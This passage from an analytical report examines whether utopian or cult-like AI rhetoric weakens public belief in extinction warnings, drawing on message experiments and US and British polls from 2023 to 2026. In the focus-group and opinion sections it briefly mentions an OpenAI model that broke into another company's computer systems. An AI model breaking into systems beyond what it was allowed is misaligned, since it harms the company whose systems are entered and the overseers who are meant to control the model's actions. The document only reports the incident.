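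Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the poor result: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with dangers unconnected to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have not tested these explanations on AI. The first fits their data poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet did better. The lack of a personal connection seems a better explanation, because participants in their focus groups kept returning to the suicides of teenagers who had used chatbots, and messages about children were among the strongest.

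Social Change Lab's British trial came closer to testing action. It compared 11 arguments to find out which harms move people "from concern to action", according to Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives some of the scores for willingness to act, including 100 for environmental harms, 58 for job losses, 38 for harm to relationships and 14 for extinction. The scores are relative, so 14 does not mean that 14% of readers were willing to act. More than a quarter of all participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation, but that overall figure can't show whether people who had read about extinction signed less often than the rest.

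Different messages did best in the American and British tests, partly because the American test included none about the environment. In both tests, messages about jobs did much better than messages about extinction.

Neither result contradicts Hoes and Gilardi, because people can believe a warning without ranking it first or acting on it. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 60% chance that her sister will lose her job to AI. After reading alarming headlines, she might raise the first figure to 10% but still worry more about her sister's job. She might also spend her only free evening at a meeting about a nearby data centre, because the council could refuse permission for it. The headlines would then appear to work in a study that measured her beliefs, but not in one that measured her priorities or actions.

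People also don't always do what they say they would do. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* describes a study in which people said that gentle, polite climate messages would motivate them. When the researchers tested messages on 350,000 people on social media, urgent and directive ones did better. Clicking on an advertisement is a very small action, but it is actual behavior rather than a prediction. Trippenbach and colleagues' messages might also rank differently if they ran as real appeals.

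Campaigners have good reason to take these rankings seriously, but they are weak evidence of the enthusiasts' influence. Extinction could come last even among people who have never heard of a machine god, because it seems remote and they can't see what to do about it.

### Exaggeration and tone

If people judge a warning by its style, changing the wording should change how they react even when the facts stay the same. Hou and colleagues' main experiment tested this with a mild change in style. They gave 718 people seven or eight pages of neutral explanation about either chatbot technology or recommendation systems. Half of the texts used anthropomorphic language, which describes machines in human terms. In the anthropomorphic version, nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other version refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

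The difference in wording had almost no effect. For 12 of the 13 opinions that Hou and colleagues measured, the data favoured the hypothesis that the two versions worked equally well, and for the other they were inconclusive. Hou and colleagues suggest that readers respond more to a text's content than to its wording. This is mildly reassuring for scientists who slip into dramatic language. But stronger language might still put readers off, because people are more used to hearing that a computer "thinks" than that it is a god. The results also come from a single reading, so they can't show the effect of years of such language.

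There is better evidence that people dislike grand promises about AI. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) asked almost 6,200 Americans whether they agreed with quotations from well-known people, without naming the speakers. In one, Marc Andreessen called AI possibly the best thing civilisation has ever created and its development a moral obligation. Among voters, 32% agreed and 31% disagreed. Sam Altman's more practical praise of AI as a way to speed up scientific progress did better, with 38% agreeing and 18% disagreeing. The most popular quotation, with 60% agreeing, was Pope Leo XIV's call for the builders of AI to "cultivate moral discernment".

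The quotations differed in much more than hype, and a call for powerful people to be careful is easy to agree with. Toscano and Stone's institute also campaigns against federal limits on state AI laws, though they tried to word the survey neutrally. None of the quotations warned of extinction, so the survey shows that Andreessen's style of praise divides people, but it doesn't show that this praise makes them doubt anyone else.

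Focus groups reacted to utopian promises in much the same way. In Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservative and liberal Americans listened to scripts about AI and recorded their reactions with a dial. One script made the techno-optimist case against regulation. Participants did not believe many of its "miraculous claims" about health, long life, food and the economy. They also distrusted the more modest promise that AI would be an "infinitely patient tutor" for children.

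### Scientists, journalists and executives

The cleanest test of whether the speaker matters is an experiment on messages about AI's effect on the environment. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports this preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans. Some participants read that AI saves energy, others read that it uses a lot of energy, and a control group read neither message. Each message came from either a scientist or a journalist.

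In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, the content of a text had a large effect on people's views, while the speaker had almost none. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive texts raised people's view of AI's environmental impact by 20.5 points and the negative ones lowered it by 29.4. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and 30.4 when it came from a journalist. The speaker made a significant difference to only one of the outcomes measured, a preference for fridges with AI. But both speakers were respectable, and the journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so the experiment can't show how people would have responded to the same figures from the founder of a church.

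The negative texts also lowered people's expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by 10.5 points, while the positive texts had no clear effect on those expectations. This may mean that bad news about AI affects other opinions more easily than good news does. Brodeur and colleagues suggest a simpler possible explanation, that their positive text was mainly about energy use in buildings while their negative one was about AI more broadly.

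Fame may matter more than profession. *Paper summary* describes an early study by Alexia Georgiadis in which Americans and Dutch people saw media items about the risk of extinction from AI. One reader of the results noticed that a CNN clip with Stephen Hawking seemed especially effective, and suggested that Hawking had the reputation of a genius without being as politically divisive as Elon Musk. That explanation is plausible, but the items also differed in content.

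Engagious found some support for the idea that executives divide audiences. In July 2026, its safety script cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei to justify concern about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face's systems, which most participants had not heard about. This had a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants no longer saw talk of catastrophe as implausible fearmongering.

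Engagious gives no number of participants, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the incident may not account for all of the improvement. The new script also admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. Participants brought up *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but still found it more convincing than the old script. A warning that resembles science fiction can apparently still convince people if the speaker acknowledges the resemblance and can point to something that has really happened.

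In the July groups, participants supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. Someone who is unconvinced by what Musk or Altman says about extinction may therefore still want the government to test their companies' models.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared people who saw a utopian or cult-like speaker before a sober warning with people who saw only the warning. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much such speakers help or harm the people who warn about AI.

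Hoes and Gilardi had suitable participants and questions, but nobody in their experiments read about both benefits and extinction. They also used ChatGPT to rewrite every headline in the style of *The New York Times*, which kept differences in style from affecting the results but would also have removed any prophetic tone. Engagious tested a techno-optimist script and a safety script, but it does not report their order or whether hearing one changed reactions to the other. The flank experiments on climate and animal rights showed people an extreme group before a moderate one, but both groups were on the same side of the issue.

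The most direct sign of guilt by association is a single comment in Field's survey. Asked what was wrong with the reading, one expert complained that its forecast "smells strongly of the same bullshit thinking that Kurzweil used", probably referring to Aschenbrenner's essay. But the expert objected to Ray Kurzweil's method of extending a trend in computing power until it reaches human intelligence, not to his hopes of immortality. If many experts react this way, a plainer style won't help much, and people who warn about AI will need arguments that don't depend on such trends.

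The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could have half the participants read about a church that worships AI and the other half read about an equally strange church that has nothing to do with technology. Everyone would then read the same warning from Geoffrey Hinton, say whether they believed it and trusted him, and decide whether to sign a petition under their own names. Each half would need about 800 people for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.14 standard deviations, the gain that moderates made in Simpson and colleagues' experiments. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had 4,800 people in four groups. Having some participants read the warning a week later would also show whether any contrast effect lasts that long.

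## Public opinion as extreme claims became more visible

If claims that AI will become a god or that doom is certain discredited warnings about AI, opinion polls should show three patterns. The share of people who fear extinction should have fallen as such claims became more visible. People who distrust the leaders of AI companies should also dismiss the danger that some of those leaders describe. And people who hear the most about AI should be the least worried, since they presumably encounter extreme claims most often. Polls can test these predictions only roughly, because no pollster seems to have asked people how many extreme claims they had heard.

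### Fear of extinction since 2023

In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI might wipe out humanity. About 46% were very or somewhat concerned. Earlier questions might have alarmed respondents, since one mentioned fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". YouGov therefore ran a second survey of 1,000 citizens that also asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, let people answer that AI could not end humanity, and moved the alarming question later. The result was again 46%.

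Later surveys measured the same fear. The November 2023 figure below comes from YouGov (2023), the 2024 figure from a MarketingProfs summary, and the last two from a 2025 YouGov article.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Public concern fell by ten points in twenty months and then recovered most of the loss. The fall is consistent with extreme claims discrediting concerns about AI risk, and Marc Andreessen published his manifesto during those months. But fear also tends to fade when a subject leaves the headlines, and the first survey came just after the open letter calling for a pause. A discrediting effect is harder to square with the recovery, because the extreme claims continued. In 2025, Robert Geraci was still surprised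 by how far they had spread.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives stayed level, at 45% and then 44%. Different wording probably can't explain this result. YouGov's second survey in April 2023 got the same answer despite considerable changes to the surrounding questions, and a new wording would have had to raise concern among liberals but not conservatives. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because even with only 300 liberals in each survey, random variation would produce a 19-point change less than once in a thousand tries.

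People who used AI more or said they knew a great deal about it were more likely to be concerned about it causing human extinction. In April 2023, 63% of those who used AI tools at least somewhat often were concerned, compared with 37% of those who never used them. In late 2024, the figure was 49% among people who said they knew a great deal about AI and 36% among all adults. This is only indirect evidence about the effect of extreme claims, since someone can use a chatbot every day without hearing of fringe ideas such as a church of AI. Age may also explain part of the difference, because adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned.

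YouGov's second survey also contained a small experiment on whether criticism discredits a warning. It randomly gave people one of three questions about a six-month pause in some AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it described the open letter and the fears expressed in it, and 60% when it also included critics' view that the letter overstated the risks. Each group had only about 330 people, so the experiment could have missed a difference of less than about eight points. It also tested a much milder criticism than the accusation of being a cult.

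### Before and after the September warnings

Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed Americans in June 2026, before Jacob Coxon's resignation made extinction a leading news story. It found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. The share who were more concerned had risen from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in the summer of 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52% for the next three years as chatbots, manifestos and warnings continued to appear.

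Public First, a London polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico on 13–15 September, within a week of Coxon's announcement. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity (17% thought it "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate). Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. On future development, 48% wanted to pause because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted to continue for the benefits.

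Three days later, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. Most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The most detailed results came at the end of the month from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When they had to choose, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six percent supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

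People's expectations of AI in their own lives barely changed between Quinnipiac's March and September polls. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good than harm. In September, after a month of headlines about extinction, the figures were 53% and 34%.

The two results don't conflict, because someone can find AI useful at work this year and still fear what it will do in ten years. But the answers about daily life stayed steady, which is a reason for caution about the 73%. That figure may include many people who were already worried in March and whom the September warnings did not affect.

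### Accepting the danger without trusting the speakers

In the same Quinnipiac survey, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none, and 73% were concerned about human survival. These figures add up to 147%, so at least 47% of respondents were both distrustful and concerned. About half of adults therefore distrusted the speakers and also feared the danger, which is the opposite of what the second prediction requires.

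There are several ways to hold both views. Distrust can itself be a reason for fear, since a person who thinks AI executives care only about power has a reason to worry about what they build. In a CBS News (2026) poll from May, 78% thought companies promoted AI to give themselves more power, and 71% thought they did so to make scientific and medical advances, which means many respondents must have believed both.

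People can also distrust someone in general and still believe a particular admission, as when a car dealer says that a car has bad brakes. About half of the people in the Politico survey thought that AI leaders who warned of extinction meant what they said. Only 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make the products seem more powerful, a suspicion that several commentators voiced that month.

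Finally, the fear may not depend on AI executives. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press he thought people could relate to *Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote him alongside a late-September poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

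Quinnipiac asked about company leaders, some of whom warn about AI, promise paradise, or do both. Its question doesn't measure how much the public trusts Geoffrey Hinton or a researcher who has just resigned. Distrust of the industry had also grown before September. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier.

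Belief leads to action much less reliably. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters at the start of the summer, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high. Only about 2% thought extinction likely and ranked AI in their top two, or roughly one in 14 of those who expected extinction. Voters who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to treat it as a priority.

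Extreme rhetoric could contribute to this gap if people believe the warning but do not want to be associated with the people who give it. A sense that extinction is remote could contribute just as easily. The survey took place before Coxon resigned, and more voters may have ranked AI highly by the autumn.

### Belief in the promises

Americans are less convinced than AI developers that AI will soon do extraordinary things. *The AI expectations gap*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, reported that in August surveys, 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do but disagreed about the next few years. Employees who are excited about their work may have been more likely to respond.

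Most adults did not expect a Nobel-level discovery from AI within four years, though that is a more modest hope than immortality or a machine god. Vaguer promises had more support. *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It* (Weimer, 2026) reports that 61% believed AI could open up new possibilities and relieve suffering, including 65% of both Kamala Harris's and Donald Trump's supporters. Yet three quarters of Americans thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions.

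The polls suggest that many people judge the promises and the warnings separately. If people judged them together, those who doubted the promises should also doubt the warnings, yet far more than 39% say they are worried about human survival. This comparison is imperfect because it is harder to agree with a forecast that has a deadline than with a general worry. It would be better to ask the same people about both, over the same period, but there seems to be no published poll of this kind.

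### Why these polls do not form a trend

Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare, and that most surveys show opinion at a single moment. Treating separate surveys as a trend can mislead, as the four questions from 2026 in the table show. The first question comes from a YouGov survey about technology in general.

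| Pollster or source, date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concern that a technology will end the human race | 41% concerned |
| Jain, May–June | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% say likely |
| Politico, mid-September | How great the risk is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% say moderate or greater |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, late September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

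The poll questions differ too much to treat the results as a trend, even though the figures, read in order, appear to show fear of extinction falling by a third in the spring and then nearly tripling by the end of September. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction could answer "not likely" to Jain's question, "moderate" to Politico's and "very concerned" to Quinnipiac's. "Could potentially threaten" is also much easier to accept than "is likely to".

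Comparing separate polls in the same way can also produce a decline. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 9–11 May, 71% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast. In the Associated Press poll of 24–28 September, 64% did. Treating these results as a trend would imply that Americans became more relaxed about the speed of AI, even though the second poll took place during the most alarming month of AI news so far.

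Answers also depend on the choices that pollsters offer. In Gallup's survey, 39% thought AI did more harm than good, compared with 53% in Quinnipiac's. The difference is largely because Gallup let people answer that the harm and the good were equal, and 52% chose that. Similarly, someone campaigning for a pause could cite Politico to claim that about half the country wants one, while an opponent could cite Quinnipiac's figure of 30%.

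Questions about being "concerned" have a further weakness because people express concern about almost anything. In YouGov's second survey of April 2023, a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity. More people were concerned that AI would end the human race (46%) than were concerned about the human race ending at all (43%), which is illogical. AI came fifth of the nine threats, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change. Changes in the answers to an identical question therefore mean more than the level of concern in any one survey, which means little by itself.

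Answers to different survey questions can even move in opposite directions over the same years. In July 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published research that found the share of people who said AI made them feel worried had fallen over three years, to around four in ten. Voters in that research were more worried about economic disruption than about AI escaping human control. But a person can get used to AI in daily life and feel less worried while coming to think that extinction is more likely.

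### What a rise in concern can and cannot show

Even if surveys had asked identical questions throughout, they would not show why opinion changed. Between 2023 and 2026, AI became far more capable, an OpenAI model broke into another company's computers, and Americans became more worried about their jobs. In Pew's surveys, the share who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. Any of these developments could have made liberals more worried about extinction, even if rhetoric had no effect.

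For the same reason, a rise in concern does not prove that extreme rhetoric was harmless. Suppose that 45% of people feared extinction from AI in 2023, and that better AI and news of accidents would have raised the figure to 65% by 2026. If extreme rhetoric led five in every hundred people to dismiss the subject instead, pollsters would find 60%. They would report a rise of 15 points, although it would have been 20 without the rhetoric. The polls are evidence against a discrediting effect large enough to outweigh everything else that happened, but they cannot rule out a small or moderate one.

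Surveys that return to the same people are more informative. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in February and March. If researchers also asked panel members what they had read or heard, they could check whether those who had come across a church of AI became less worried than those who had not, much as Social Change Lab did with awareness of Just Stop Oil. They would still have to account for possible differences between people who notice such stories and people who don't.

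Opinion outside the United States could also help explain the rise in worry, since a purely American cause should not affect it. In the week of the September warnings, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a similar rise in Britain. Britons had read much the same news, so the British rise mainly weakens explanations that depend on American politics.

### The partisan gap

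American politics probably explains part of the difference between liberals and conservatives. Comparing two groups within one poll is more reliable than comparing two polls, because any odd wording affects both groups. Several surveys from September 2026 found a partisan gap, though its size varied. In the Politico survey, 70% of 2024 Harris voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, compared with 60% of Trump voters. In the Associated Press poll, about three quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious.

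The partisan gap over the speed of AI development had been much smaller in the spring, when YouGov found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. The questions were not identical, so comparing the figures may overstate how much the gap grew. But the public dispute became more partisan in September, when President Trump opposed a slowdown and dismissed warnings of extinction. Voters often adopt the positions of leaders they support and reject those of leaders they dislike.

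The parties had started to switch places before then. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes surveys from late 2024 and the summer of 2026 about confidence in AI to act in the public interest. Confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans, while overall confidence remained at 46%. If either AI enthusiasts or people who warn about AI had lost credibility generally, confidence would have moved the same way in both parties. The change of president between the two surveys more easily explains the swap, since each party was more confident in AI when its own side governed.

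The enthusiasts may still have contributed to the gap. Liberals who saw technology investors side with Trump may have become more suspicious of the investors' promises about AI, and so more willing to believe that it was dangerous. In that case, techno-utopian rhetoric would have made liberals more receptive to the warnings because they disliked the speakers. Concern among conservatives might likewise have stayed level because two effects cancelled out, with news about AI raising it and labels such as "doomer" lowering it. Nobody has tested either explanation. Some worried people may also have begun to call themselves liberals between 2023 and 2026, which would widen the gap without anyone changing their mind about AI.

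The partisan gap is much narrower when people are asked what governments should do. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. In the Politico survey, Trump voters preferred a pause to continued development by 44% to 40%. They were as likely as Harris voters to consider it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity. An analysis by Travis M. for the website Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern about AI, although conservatives worried slightly less about inequality and discrimination.

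Neither party has yet persuaded the public that it should handle AI. In the Associated Press poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither the Democrats nor the Republicans on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better equipped to deal with it. Many voters who worry about AI therefore have no party they would naturally follow on the issue, so their opinions may still depend on which speakers they hear.
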